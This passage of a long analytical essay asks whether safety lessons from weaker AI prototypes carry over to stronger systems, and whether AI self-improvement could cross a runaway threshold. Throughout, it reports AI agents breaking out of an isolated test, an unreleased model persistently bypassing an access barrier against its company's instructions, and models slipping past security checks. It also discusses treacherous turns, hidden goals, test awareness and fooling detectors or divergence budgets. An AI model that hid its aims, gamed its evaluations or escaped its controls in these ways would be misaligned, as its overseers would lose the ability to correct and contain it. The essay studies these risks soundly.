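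So builders had an early, low-stakes warning of this tendency, as the argument predicts. But the tendency was still there years later, in systems where it could have much larger effects. An early warning gives people time, but whether they use it well depends on whether the argument's other premises hold.

A related worry was that a very capable AI might misunderstand what its users meant, like a machine that treats the sun as a problem because someone told it to keep a street corner evenly lit. Current chatbots usually understand ordinary requests well enough to avoid such mistakes. Karnofsky had partly expected this. He noted that people could judge the intelligence of Siri, the phone assistant, only by how helpful it was, so friendliness might come naturally with success. But a model can understand what a tester wants and still exploit a fault in the scoring, so the more serious part of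 the worry remains.

The premise holds less well for deception. The old fear was that an AI would behave well during testing and pursue its own aims once it had enough power. To do that, a system needs some understanding of what its testers expect and when they are watching. The boat-racing program lacked this understanding, so people would not have seen deception however long they studied it. Researchers have now observed some deceptive behaviour in leading models, and it is encouraging that this happened well before any system could take over the world. But these were the most capable models of the day, and researchers could not have practised on much weaker ones.

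The same problem arises when prototypes are used to test the argument that most goals give an AI reason to preserve itself and acquire resources. A translation program does neither, but it has no means to, and Drexler points out that a system with a bounded task may have no use for either anyway. The program's good behaviour is therefore weak evidence of how an agent would behave if it ran for weeks with access to money and computers. Not seeing a bad tendency in a system is informative only if the system had both the ability and the opportunity to show it.

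Abilities that appear suddenly make this worse. A skill can go from almost nothing to fairly good within two or three releases, so a model can be the first with both a dangerous skill and the tendency to misuse it. Its predecessor might have had the same tendency, but testers could not have seen it because that model lacked the skill.

Faults also don't reliably shrink from one version to the next. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October 2026, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised tasks in internal tests. OpenAI had begun to release GPT-6 Astra only weeks earlier. This case partly supports the argument from prototypes, because testers found the problem while OpenAI could still hold the model back. But it also shows that a company can't treat one releasable model as evidence that the next will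 be releasable. OpenAI had to test the new model from scratch, and the model's safety depended on those tests being good enough.

### What keeps a failure survivable

Each version of the argument relies on a different reason why an early failure would do limited damage, and each reason can stop applying as systems improve or people give them more access.

| Version | Why an early failure does limited damage | When the protection ends |
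|---|---|---|
| Goertzel | The AGI is still childlike and its teachers are present | It can resist or mislead its teachers |
| Karnofsky | A tool displays its answer and a person decides | People let it act without review |
| Drexler | Each service has a bounded task | One general agent takes on many tasks |
| OpenAI | Each release is only somewhat stronger than the last | A release can do severe harm before anyone responds |
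| AI as a normal technology | Organisations withhold important decisions until the AI has proved itself | The AI can do harm without anyone adopting it |

Society can survive a failure that is terrible for the people it harms. One company's tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, seemed highly accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. The developers had let it use whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, but that information comes too late to provide a useful warning. Hospitals could stop using the tool and other developers could learn from the mistake, but neither would help the patients whose sepsis it had already missed.

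People could recover from that failure because the tool only gave advice, was used in particular hospitals and had an off switch. Each of these protections can disappear while the underlying fault stays the same. If a company gives a chatbot access to email and a bank account, a mistake that used to affect only the chatbot's writing can now cause a wrong payment. If the company publishes the model's weights, it can no longer withdraw the model. OpenAI accepts that developers should consider how a malicious user could modify a model before they publish its weights. A modest increase in capability can therefore come with a large loss of control.

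Keeping a prototype private helps only if the developer can contain it. Drexler thought that basic AI research could be fast and recursive "yet non-problematic", because the applications that need careful management would lie outside it. But the break-in at Hugging Face began in OpenAI's own tests, which were supposed to reveal such behaviour safely. No customer had adopted the agents, and OpenAI had meant to isolate them from the outside world.

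Researchers learn the most about a dangerous system from a prototype with similar skills, access and freedom to act. Those same features make the prototype's failures dangerous. Researchers can remove some of them, for example by testing a strong model inside a simulated network, but then they can't be sure it would behave the same way in a real one.

This matters especially for OpenAI's hope that more capable AI will help to align superintelligence, which the company says is "not yet proven". The MIRI author replies that nobody knows how capable a system must be to solve the alignment problem, or to cause a global catastrophe. If AI can solve the problem long before it can cause a catastrophe, people would have a long series of helpful and survivable prototypes. If the two levels are close together, or the dangerous one comes first, the first system that could really help would also be able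 to kill everyone. The author adds that scientists have no duty to run an experiment they expect to kill them. OpenAI would agree about superintelligence, judging by its rule against deploying systems it cannot control, but it can follow that rule only if it recognises such a system before running it in a way that could do serious harm.

More prototypes do not automatically reduce the total risk. If each of thirty successive systems had an independent 1% chance of an unrecoverable failure, the chance of at least one such failure would be about 26%. With ten systems, it would be about 10%. The extra twenty prototypes make people safer only if the lessons from them reduce the risk of later systems enough to offset the risk of the added attempts. Boat-racing programs add practically no risk of irreversible disaster, but systems that can break into real companies do add some. The premise that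 failures are survivable no longer holds at all at the first critical try, when a system able to cause irreversible catastrophe runs for the first time.

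## Whether lessons from weaker systems hold for stronger ones

Builders may have tested hundreds of weaker systems before they reach the first critical try. How much that testing helps depends on transfer, the degree to which a safety lesson or fix found on a weaker system still holds for a stronger one. Builders will already have solved most of the problems that matter if transfer is good, but not if it is poor, however many problems they solved on the weaker systems. People who expect poor transfer have several separate reasons, and answering one often doesn't answer the others.

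### Why good behaviour can prove little

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines a long run of success that misleads everyone. An excerpt, *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, starts with driverless trucks and military drones that occasionally kill people by mistake. Accidents become rarer as engineers make the machines smarter, so people conclude from good statistics that AI gets safer as it gets smarter. Researchers then build a general AI and release it after its behavior steadily improves in an isolated test environment, and it promptly turns against them.

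Bostrom argues that a weak system with the wrong goals does best by cooperating, because people can still switch it off. Once it is strong enough to stop them, it no longer has that reason to cooperate. He calls the resulting change in behavior the treacherous turn. *Treacherous turns in the wild* (Muehlhauser, 2021) quotes him as saying that friendly and unfriendly systems would both behave well during testing, because both would want to be let out.

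A test for alignment can become almost worthless as misaligned systems get better at passing it. Suppose builders think a system is equally likely to be aligned (pursuing what they intended) or misaligned, and that an aligned system always passes. If a clumsy misaligned system passes 20% of the time, a pass raises the probability of alignment from 50% to 83%. If a skilled one passes 99% of the time, a pass raises it only to 50.3%.

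A system can make a deceptive turn only if it has goals that reach beyond its current task, understands that people are judging it, can hide its goals reliably and is willing to wait. Bostrom also describes a turn that starts without deception. An AI with the goal of making its sponsor happy is helpful and charming at first, because it has no other way to succeed. Later it works out how to implant electrodes in the pleasure centres of the sponsor's brain. Even a perfect lie detector would have found nothing wrong before the AI worked this out.

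Paul Christiano's *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022) gives a reason to doubt that a system could conceal its abilities for long. Developers constantly train models to do impressive things, and this training works against any model that holds back. People should therefore see other systems do slightly less impressive work before any system can design a dangerous technology. This argument is good for hidden abilities but weaker for hidden goals because, as Christiano accepts, systems with very different motives would all perform well in training above some level of ability.

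Boaz Barak, a researcher at OpenAI, addresses hidden goals in *A non-review of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”*, his response to a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI. He expects models to do an intern's work, then a junior employee's, then a manager's. For disaster to come without warning, all these models would have to hide their intentions perfectly while still making mistakes at other tasks. Several companies would also be running many copies, so some should get caught. Barak thinks people could still fail, but only after missing many chances.

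One commenter answered with a case in which those chances don't arise. Suppose misaligned models above ability level X can reliably avoid detection, but no model can take over until a much higher level Y. Researchers can then study only misaligned models below X, but their methods have to work at Y. The models they catch are also unrepresentative, because they hide badly. Just below X, researchers couldn't tell whether a fix had removed the scheming or made it harder to detect. Barak agreed that scheming is among the harder things to study, but he thought current models could still provide useful insights, even if the insight is that the problem gets worse with scale.

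### A test that nobody can repeat

Yudkowsky's main argument in *AGI Ruin* (2022) would apply even if no AI ever deceived anyone. He thinks people would work out how to align a superintelligence within a hundred years if they had unlimited retries. But nobody can train a system by letting it do lethal things and then correcting it. Training has to happen where failure is harmless, and its effects have to carry over to conditions where failure kills everyone.

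He expects those conditions to differ a lot. A more intelligent system has options that its predecessors lacked, so new problems can appear, and old ones that a patch had suppressed can return. Some problems may appear only when the system really could defeat its builders. If abilities rise sharply, many safeguards could fail at about the same time.

*A Closer Look at Before and After*, an online supplement to the 2025 book, compares testing a weaker AI to choosing a dictator. You could make your co-worker Bob the mock dictator of a town to see whether he abuses his power. But the townspeople are watching and can still throw him out, so you learn little about what he would do with an army. Researchers could try to convince an AI that it has a real chance to seize power, but that tests only an AI weak enough to be fooled, not the stronger one that will see a real chance.

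The supplement says that engineers who understand their subject very well, such as space probe designers, sometimes succeed at the first attempt, but that AI researchers probably don't understand theirs nearly well enough. Even Newton's mechanics, which made excellent predictions in a great many areas, fails near the speed of light. One of the few early hints of its limits was a slight oddity in Mercury's orbit.

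The argument holds only if a system could cause irreversible harm, being able to do so changes how it behaves, and people lack a theory that predicts the change.

Christiano agrees that there is only one critical try, but objects that Yudkowsky often goes from this to claiming that people can't learn anything from experiments beforehand. *AGI Ruin* says that people can gather all sorts of information from weaker systems, so the disagreement is about how much of it will still apply to stronger ones. Yudkowsky guesses that around half of a superintelligence's alignment problems will first appear after systems begin to deceive their overseers. Christiano replies that this hardly changes the odds, because people will die anyway if they fail to solve deception, and can study whatever problems come next if they solve it.

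Christiano also thinks a fix doesn't have to survive one big leap in intelligence, because developers can keep training a system as its ability gradually rises. This is convincing for anything they can keep measuring, since they can repair a little damage at each step, but less convincing for a choice that no earlier system has faced. A fix might still work there, because neural networks often behave sensibly in unfamiliar situations and would be of little use if they didn't.

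### From problems A, B and C to problem D

A commenter asked Barak whether he meant that fixing problems A, B and C shows how well the same methods would work on a separate problem D, a system that tries to take over once it can. Barak preferred to think of one series, in which people learn from problems A₁ to Aₙ and then face Aₙ₊₁, a slightly harder problem of the same kind. He said that models already work in the real world and that there won't be a single "Game Day".

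Barak's picture is right for many faults. A stronger model that leaks more private data than a weaker one presents much the same problem. A takeover attempt is different if the system gains nothing by showing a tendency to attempt one earlier. Barak, however, expects this tendency to change gradually from model to model and to be visible long before it is catastrophic. So whether D belongs to the series depends on whether weaker systems will make similar attempts and fail.

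A long record of repairs also shows only that a team can fix problems after they happen, not that it can prevent them from happening the first time. A team that has been surprised by each problem so far will probably be surprised by the next one. A record of predicting and preventing small problems would be much better evidence. One commenter on Barak's post asked for something similar, namely failure rates near zero on safety tasks that today's models are capable of doing properly.

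Builders could also raise the stakes gradually. They would give each new model slightly more important work, and limit how far its behaviour departs from that of a model they already trust. A common measure of the departure in any one situation is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

$$D = \sum_a p(a)\,\ln\frac{p(a)}{q(a)}$$

Here p(a) is the probability that the new model takes action a, and q(a) is the probability that the trusted model does. Builders could average D over all the situations a model encounters and reject any model whose average exceeds a fixed limit.

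Critics object that such a budget guards against random errors but not against an optimising adversary, a process that searches for the most harmful change the budget allows. Suppose the new model differs from the trusted model in only one situation in a million, where it always takes a dangerous action that the trusted model would take once in a million times. The average divergence is one millionth of ln(1,000,000), or about 0.000014. If a harmless model instead differs in one conversation in a hundred, where it always uses a greeting that the trusted model used half the time, its divergence is about 0.007. That is roughly 500 times as large, so a budget that permits the new greeting also permits the dangerous change.

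This objection is decisive only if something is searching for the dangerous change. Ordinary training isn't especially likely to find it unless the change happens to increase reward or a misaligned model can influence its own training. Even critics of the budget agree that raising the stakes gradually is much safer than giving a new model a critical job immediately, though they are less sure that builders will always be able to choose the gradual approach.

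Another commenter on Barak's post described how a staged test might work. Suppose a system's real chance of taking over rises by one percentage point a day, and it acts only when it estimates that chance at 23%. If testers make it overestimate by five points, it acts on day 18, when its real chance is 18%, and people have an 82% chance of stopping it and learning from the attempt. If the system waits for an estimate of 99%, the same trick exposes it only when its real chance is 94%. The commenter stressed that nobody knows the threshold, or whether a system would decide this way at all.

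### The same flaw in a more capable system

A fix can work just as well on a more capable system and still no longer be good enough, because that system exploits any remaining flaw more fully. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) studies this mathematically. In its model, a designer has true preferences over outcomes but can give the system only an approximation of them. The system learns how the world works and then chooses the plan that scores best on the approximation.

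Marklund and colleagues compare a system that acts at random with a very capable one that pursues an objective unrelated to what people want. The random system achieves nothing and does little harm, while the capable one can make the world nearly worthless to people. They prove that, under certain conditions, almost any fixed objective that rewards outcomes leads a sufficiently capable system to catastrophe. To avoid this, the designer would have to supply an impractically large amount of information about human preferences.

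One of their examples is an AI that maintains the software for an electricity grid, with a reward based partly on how few outages occur. An incompetent version could barely get a change accepted, so it could not black out a region. In their model, a moderately capable system can be both safe and useful. Builders working through a series of prototypes could therefore see the objective work better and better until the system's capability passed the safe range.

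This is a theorem about idealised systems, not a measurement of real ones. It also assumes the objective stays fixed. Developers who revise the objective as they go, or who reward particular actions instead of outcomes, are in a better position. But they need to know when to revise, which again depends on noticing a problem in time.

### Problems that testing does not show

People usually solve technical problems by trying a design, seeing what goes wrong and trying again. John Wentworth's *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022) argues that if this approach works for AI, humanity will probably survive. He therefore wants safety researchers to concentrate on the cases where this approach fails.

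Wentworth's simplest case is a software executive who pays developers to reduce the error messages on a dashboard. The developers fix some errors, but they also stop the program from reporting others. Customers have as many problems as before, and the executive can no longer see them. Wentworth thinks AI developers make the executive's mistake when they train a model on human ratings, because the model learns to do whatever looks good to the raters. This can happen with a weak model that has no intention to deceive, because raters consistently overlook some kinds of error and training favours those errors.

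Sometimes nobody knows what to look for. Wentworth imagines a user who asks an AI for a cheap fusion generator and gets one that works, but never thinks to ask whether someone could turn it into a bomb. Leaded petrol made engines run more smoothly, but a laboratory trial could not reveal harm that took decades of widespread use to appear.

Problem-hiding occurs only if builders train against the same signals they use to find problems. The fusion and petrol cases arise only if no test triggers the failure and nobody thinks to ask about it. Critics reply that Wentworth treats iteration as either working or failing, when feedback can be more or less prompt and reliable. Researchers can also sometimes restate a problem to make it easier to test, and they may neglect this if they work only on cases where iteration fails.

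Anthropic has proposed a method called "Bumpers" that relies heavily on iteration. The company would keep looking for warning signs and correcting the model until the complete system was well aligned as far as anyone could tell. If the model kept failing in consistent ways, the company would change its plans. It would also keep monitoring the model after release. Wentworth's essay warns against repeating a process until nobody can see any problems, and Bumpers appears to do just that. The method can meet this objection only if Anthropic keeps some checks that it never trains the model against.

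Karnofsky, who in 2012 distrusted theories that nobody had tested, later explained why tests can mislead too. *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure*, on his blog Cold Takes, contrasts AI with cars, where engineers can learn most of what they need from crash tests. He describes four problems:

| Problem | How a good result misleads | What must be true | What may help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lance Armstrong (a cyclist who hid his doping) | Training against deception produces better concealment | The system can judge when it would get caught | Studying the model's internal workings; random audits |
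| King Lear (who gave his kingdom to daughters who had flattered him) | The system behaves well only while people have power over it | It can tell a test from a real opportunity | Training against the worst behaviour in simulated opportunities |
| Lab mice | Weak systems don't show the behaviour at all | The behaviour needs abilities they lack, and little time remains once systems have them | Deliberately building models that show it early |
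| First contact | Methods that suit human-like AI fail on far more capable AI | Far greater ability brings new ways of thinking or coordinating | Karnofsky offers no specific remedy |

The lab mice problem has become less serious since Karnofsky described it, because researchers can now study deceptive behaviour in leading models. They also build "model organisms", models with a deliberately introduced fault. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that many early demonstrations of misalignment came from such research, and that Evan Hubinger of Anthropic values it because it lets researchers test fixes repeatedly. But a fix may work differently on a fault that researchers introduced than on one that arose by itself. The Lance Armstrong problem also becomes more serious as models get better at deception.

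MIRI's *Truth and Advantage*, a response to a draft of Karnofsky's article, describes a difficulty that is not among the four he lists. A model that gets better at working things out from indirect clues may also work out facts its developers would prefer it not to know. Researchers could demonstrate this in a laboratory long before it became dangerous, but they couldn't remove it without damaging the general reasoning that makes the model useful.

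### Treating a symptom and removing a cause

How well a fix transfers depends heavily on whether it deals with the cause of a failure. A case that OpenAI reported in July 2026, and that thezvi quotes at length, shows how a safeguard can easily address only a symptom. OpenAI had trained an unreleased model to work on its own for very long periods. During an internal test, the company told the model to share its results only inside the company. The benchmark's instructions were to submit results publicly, and the model followed those instead. A barrier blocked outside access. Earlier models had given up when they met it, but this one searched for about an hour until it found a way around.

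The earlier models were not persistent enough to get past the barrier. Someone who had studied only those models could have wrongly concluded that they respected the barrier, or that it was secure. OpenAI wanted the new model to be more persistent, and this removed the unintended protection that the earlier models' lack of persistence had provided.

Closing only that gap would leave the model inclined to look for another. As thezvi points out, a smarter model should be expected to find more gaps even after people have closed the known ones. The underlying cause seems to be how training for persistence affected the model's treatment of restrictions. OpenAI tried to do more than close the gap. It paused access, wrote new tests based on what it had seen, strengthened both the model and its safeguards, and restored access under monitoring. A good way to check whether this addressed the cause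 would be to give later, more persistent models kinds of restrictions they had not met in training.

The sepsis tool that used antibiotic prescriptions as a clue relied on information that comes too late. Its developers could have caught more cases by making the alarm more sensitive, but only removing that information deals with the cause of the problem. The lesson also applies to a much stronger prediction model, because it concerns what is known at the time of the prediction, regardless of how capable the model is.

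Causes are harder to identify in language models. One commenter on Barak's post claimed that the developers of Kimi K2 had solved flattery by replacing human ratings in training with results that a computer could check and the model's criticism of its own answers. If that is right, they removed a cause of flattery rather than penalising flattering phrases. But the commenter gave no measurements, and a model may miss the same errors when criticising its answers as when writing them.

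Training against a detector is especially likely to treat only the symptom. *AGI Ruin* points out that if developers penalise every thought a detector flags as misaligned, they encourage both aligned thoughts and misaligned thoughts that are harder to detect. In either case, the detector reports fewer problems.

### Tests and transcripts that lose their value

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, can make its test behaviour unrepresentative even if the test is realistic in every other way. Karnofsky compares this to Volkswagen, whose engines turned on their emissions controls only during laboratory tests. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times as much nitrogen oxide. Independent testers could measure the cars on real roads, but nobody should test an AI by giving it a real opportunity to seize power.

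Builders therefore can't rely on a test just because it worked on the previous model. Monitoring ordinary use can catch some of what tests miss. OpenAI said its existing evaluations had missed the unwanted behaviour of its long-running model, and that it discovered the behaviour during limited, monitored internal use. That use was safe enough only because the behaviour was survivable.

Builders can also read the reasoning that many models write out before they act. In another incident in the same OpenAI report, the model got around a security check and said so openly, both in its reasoning and in its comments to the user, which made the behaviour much easier to understand. But this method works only while the reasoning stays readable and reflects what actually produces the model's actions. A commenter on Barak's post expects the reasoning to become harder to understand as human writing makes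 up less of a model's training. If developers also punish models for incriminating passages, the models may stop writing them but continue the behaviour.

Releasing a series of models can make lessons from earlier models less likely to hold for later ones, because the later models learn partly from what the earlier ones produced. Corrêa, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) simulated this in *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs*, using a small model of about four billion parameters. They gave it 1,000 planning problems in each of three areas, such as rearranging stacks of blocks. A program kept only the correct solutions, and the researchers trained the next generation on them along with correct solutions from earlier generations. After five generations, the model solved 196% more problems in two areas and 401% more in the third.

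Corrêa and colleagues also prove that this procedure is a form of reinforcement learning, in which whoever selects the outputs effectively decides what to reward. In practice, users do much of the selecting when they choose which answers to publish. If they prefer answers that safety training discourages, the next model could unlearn part of that training without anyone intending it. The experiment shows that selection can substantially change later generations of models, but it measured planning rather than safety, so it cannot show how often a safety fix would be lost.

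Testimony about using AI to supervise AI is somewhat more encouraging. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the safety organisation Redwood Research, told Transformer that basic methods for extending human oversight to smarter systems had worked better than he expected, and that people had put less effort into developing them than he had hoped. This is an experienced researcher's judgment, not a measurement of how well the methods keep working from one model to the next.

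### Which lessons carry over

A prototype is better at revealing a danger than at ruling one out. If a weak model exploits faults in its scoring, builders have good reason to expect a stronger one to do the same, unless they have removed the cause. The boat-racing program and GPT-5.6 Sol fit this pattern. But a weak model that does not seek power may only lack the ability, so its behavior does not show that a stronger model won't.

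Fixes carry over best to stronger systems when people know why they work and can check the results. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* argues that builders can keep testing and fixing a model as long as a person can read a record of what it did and correctly judge whether that was acceptable. Once the system understands the task much better than the person does, that judgment is no longer reliable. AI assistants may help people check a wider range of work, but then someone has to establish that the assistants are trustworthy.

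Research methods should stay useful for longer than particular findings. Researchers who have learned to build model organisms, hold back some tests from training and compare test behaviour with ordinary use can do the same with the next model. But they have to collect the results again each time, which is feasible only if the next model arrives slowly enough and resembles the last one. Barak himself considers it risky for one company to have no competitors and use its models only internally, because his hopes depend on many models with small differences between them and plenty of real-world use.

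Safety assurances are least likely to carry over to stronger systems when they depend on something the weaker system cannot do, such as recognise a test, keep trying when blocked or conceal its reasoning. Better training can remove each of these limits as a side effect of making the system more useful. Developers who rely on one of them need to know roughly when it will fail, and they cannot learn that from a record of good behaviour up to that point.

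## A dangerous threshold inside a gradual process

The supercritical mass in the 2012 reply stood for a self-sustaining threshold, the point at which AI-driven improvement of AI continues and grows without further human contribution. A series of small steps can contain such a point. Suppose people improve an AI system by one unit, the better system helps to produce k further units, and each of those leads to k more. While k is below 1, the total is

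$$1 + k + k^2 + k^3 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-k}$$

At k = 1 or more, the sum has no limit. Raising k from 0.5 to 0.6 lifts the sum from 2 to 2.5, but raising it by the same amount from 0.89 to 0.99 lifts the sum from about 9 to 100.

The formula leaves out time, which matters a lot for AI. The units arrive in rounds, and each round lasts as long as it takes an improvement to reach the next system and speed up research there. The table counts the original unit as the first round.

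| k | Total from one unit | Rounds until half the total has arrived | Time at six months a round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 6 months |
| 0.9 | 10 | 7 | 3.5 years |
| 0.99 | 100 | 69 | 34.5 years |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 693 | About 350 years |

In September 2021, Yudkowsky and Christiano argued about this in a long written exchange that began with Yudkowsky's comments on Christiano's essay *Takeoff Speeds*. Yudkowsky objected that between neutron multiplication factors (k) of 0.999 and 1.001 there is "a very huge gap in output behavior". That is true of neutrons, because most of their rounds last a tiny fraction of a second. But if each round took six months, 70 rounds would take 35 years, and the two totals would still be only about 68 and 72 units. An AI company that had only just crossed the threshold would probably notice nothing unusual. The danger comes if k keeps rising or the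 rounds get much shorter. Twenty rounds at k = 1.1 produce about 57 units, while twenty at k = 2 produce more than a million.

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, works out the timing in more detail. He defines a reproduction number

$$R = \frac{\chi a}{\sigma}$$

where a is how much a better AI could raise research productivity, χ is the fraction of that gain that survives testing and training to reach the next system, and σ is how quickly further progress gets harder. Small gains grow from round to round if R is above 1 and fade if it is below 1. If a round takes τ years, they cannot grow faster than ln(R)/τ a year, however much money or computing power the company adds. At R = 1.1 and six months a round, a gain needs at least 3.6 years to double.

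A company can therefore cross the threshold before anyone sees progress speed up. It can also make rapid progress through spending alone while R is well below 1. In one of Burtsev's simulations, R rises modestly above 1 and falls back before AI reaches his "AGI" level, but the time from that level to superintelligence still shrinks from 72 years to 12. With the strongest feedback he tried, it takes less than half a year. He chose the feedback strengths to illustrate different outcomes and did not measure them.

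Several companies can also cross the threshold together even if none has crossed it alone. Suppose each of two companies gets back 0.7 units for every unit it gains itself and 0.4 for every unit the other gains. If both gain one unit, each gets back 1.1 in the next round.

### How physicists approached a real threshold

The first nuclear pile shows that people can approach a threshold gradually and cross it safely. In 1942 Enrico Fermi's team at the University of Chicago built the pile from graphite and uranium, layer by layer, and counted neutrons at each step. Each neutron in a pile leads to an average of k neutrons in the next round. The count rises roughly in proportion to 1/(1−k), so its inverse falls towards zero as k approaches the threshold of 1. The physicists plotted the inverse to estimate how many more layers they needed.

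They could also stop the reaction by inserting rods that absorb neutrons. A small share of the neutrons come out seconds late, so the reaction in a pile just above the threshold grows slowly enough for people to control.

Yudkowsky points out that an almost critical pile existed "one hour earlier" than the critical one. He means that a precursor may arrive too late to help. But Fermi's team could approach the threshold safely without spending a year on a slightly weaker pile, because they could measure their distance from the threshold directly and stop the process.

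Neither condition holds well for AI. A capability index measures how good the models are, whereas k depends on how much a better model speeds up the research that produces its successor. Fermi's team could also use neutron physics to predict roughly what another layer would do, but AI companies have no comparable theory for predicting how much their next model will raise k.

A company can stop its own training runs, but it can't stop other companies' runs or recall published weights. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported Amodei's 2026 call for a voluntary slowdown, while Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and President Trump disagreed with it. AI agents can also look for ways around their controls, which a nuclear pile can't do. OpenAI's agents had already broken out of a test environment meant to isolate them.

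### What the history of invention can settle

People who expect the approach to AGI to be gentle often point to steam engines. The early engines of Savery and Newcomen wasted most of their energy, and people used them as pumps. It took a long time to build an engine powerful enough to move its own weight. In an older LessWrong thread, a commenter claimed that first prototypes generally accomplish little and need much more work, and that this is true even of machine tools and computers, which people use to make the next generation.

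Yudkowsky answers that a precursor can contain nearly all of a technology and still have almost none of its effect. He cites technologies that had no weak working version. The Wright brothers built prototypes before their Flyer, but none that flew 80% slower. Nobody launched a cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin that used 95% of the same ideas and handled a tenth as many transactions.

These examples conflate a first version's power relative to later versions with its absolute power. The first steam engines and the first atomic bombs were both far weaker than their successors, but the Hiroshima bomb still destroyed a city. The Wright Flyer crossed a sharp threshold, since a machine either flies or doesn't, but its first flight changed little outside aviation. A first AGI that was weaker than its successors would be reassuring only if it were also too weak to do irreversible harm, and we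 can't establish that from the history of other inventions.

Machine tools and computers are the closest precedents, because they help to make their own successors. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff et al., 2026) cites estimates that in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, past discoveries do not speed up new ones enough to sustain growth by themselves, so steady progress has required more and more research effort. But people supplied that effort. Another commenter in the LessWrong thread remarked that Kitty Hawk, where the Wrights first flew, would have been different if aeroplanes had been as good at designing aeroplanes as at flying.

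This also helps answer the anonymous researcher who doubted in 2012 that human-level AI would lead straight to superhuman AI. One AI equal to one researcher would add very little. But a company that could run a million copies cheaply might gain a lot, unless the copies all had to wait for the same computers to run their experiments.

Christiano expected the crossover to be gradual. He predicted poor coding assistants, then slightly better ones, which would speed up programming considerably before any takeover. He asked why AI would overtake human researchers only when it could double its ability in ten seconds, and not much earlier, when doubling still took about a year. Coding assistants have largely followed his prediction. A study found that early-2025 tools slowed experienced programmers down, but Anthropic's engineers now report large gains.

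But even Christiano's version doesn't leave people much time. Once AI makes the whole field of AI research twice as fast, he said, the next doubling might take six months and the one after that three. If the intervals kept halving, they would add up to only a year. He also said takeoff could be sudden if people refused to use AI to speed up AI research, or were unable to, and then one day became willing.

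### How strong the feedback is now

Cunningham and colleagues try to estimate how close AI research is to a self-sustaining acceleration, in which progress keeps speeding up without more people or computing power. This is a slightly weaker condition than progress continuing without people, because people could still be doing some of the work. Full automation wouldn't guarantee the acceleration, because each new discovery could take automated researchers more work than the last.

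In their basic model, better algorithms make AI more capable, more capable AI adds research effort, and research effort produces better algorithms. Progress accelerates by itself if

$$r \times e \times c > 1$$

where r is the return to research effort, e is the proportional increase in effort from one more unit of capability, and c is how strongly capability responds to better algorithms.

They put r at 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. They measure capability in points on Epoch's index, which gives a c of about 6.5, so doubling an algorithm's efficiency adds about 4.5 points. The condition then requires e to exceed 1/6.5, which means each extra point has to raise research effort by at least 15%.

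Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the actual increase is about 9% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI helped programmers at all. An increase of 9% per point, compounded over 16 points, is about fourfold, which matches the productivity gain that Anthropic's staff later reported from Claude Mythos Preview. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and conclude that the feedback loops are "not currently strong enough". During steady growth, r × e × c works like k in the simple formula. It is a little under 0.6, so the feedback would multiply progress from other sources by about 2.3.

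This conclusion is sensitive to the inputs. Cunningham and colleagues also list an estimate that algorithms become ten times as efficient each year. With that figure, r would be about 2.1 and the required increase would fall from the 9% they calculate to about 7%. But companies now spend far more on AI for research, so effort may be growing faster than the researchers assumed, which would lower r and raise the required increase. In a note for METR (2026), two of the researchers call the calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

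The paper also suggests estimating e as the share of research spending that goes on running AI models, multiplied by 0.15 to 0.3. To reach the threshold, a company would have to spend between half and all of its research budget on running models. Outsiders don't know the current share, but it is clearly rising. OpenAI said in July that internal coding's share of research compute had grown a hundredfold in six months. An OpenAI chart described by the programmer Willison (2026) shows the median researcher's daily spending on coding agents rising from near zero in February to roughly $600 in late August, with the steepest rise starting in late July.

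Anthropic instead measures the share of its AI R&D work that Claude "leads", meaning that Claude does most of a task from a high-level instruction while people supervise. *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) reports that this share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. To make the index, Anthropic drew about 15,000 model-development tasks from its July records, according to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家. Claude investigated how staff had done each kind of task, and a separate Claude model graded the level of automation. It found no fully autonomous work.

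Anthropic used its own models to grade its own records, and outsiders cannot easily check the result. The sharp rise also depends on where Anthropic drew the line between collaborating and leading, because many tasks could cross it after a modest improvement. A share of tasks is also not the same as a share of progress. If Claude did 26% of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, the work as a whole would go only about 1.35 times as fast. At 90% it would go ten times as fast, and at 99% a hundred times. As the share rises, the overall speed therefore depends more on the work that people still have to do.

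METR's newer and more independent estimate, from November, is that Anthropic's progress has been about 1.9 times as fast as before. Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* (2026) gives METR's range of 1.3 to 3 times, and its very uncertain estimate that AI accounts for about 80% of the speedup. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speedup. The speedup is close to Christiano's first doubling, but at one company rather than across the whole field. It doesn't show that Anthropic has crossed the threshold, since a k of only 0.5 would eventually double its rate of progress.

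Staff who used Anthropic's strongest internal model told METR that they were on average about 12 times as productive as without AI, according to The Indian Express. That is twice what they had reported with Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Taken at face value, the increase would be above Cunningham and colleagues' 15% a point if fewer than five index points separate the two models. But if staff were really 12 times as productive, the company would probably have more than doubled its pace, unless they were mostly speeding up work that was not holding progress back. METR saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks that would prevent further progress, so staff may be overestimating their gains.

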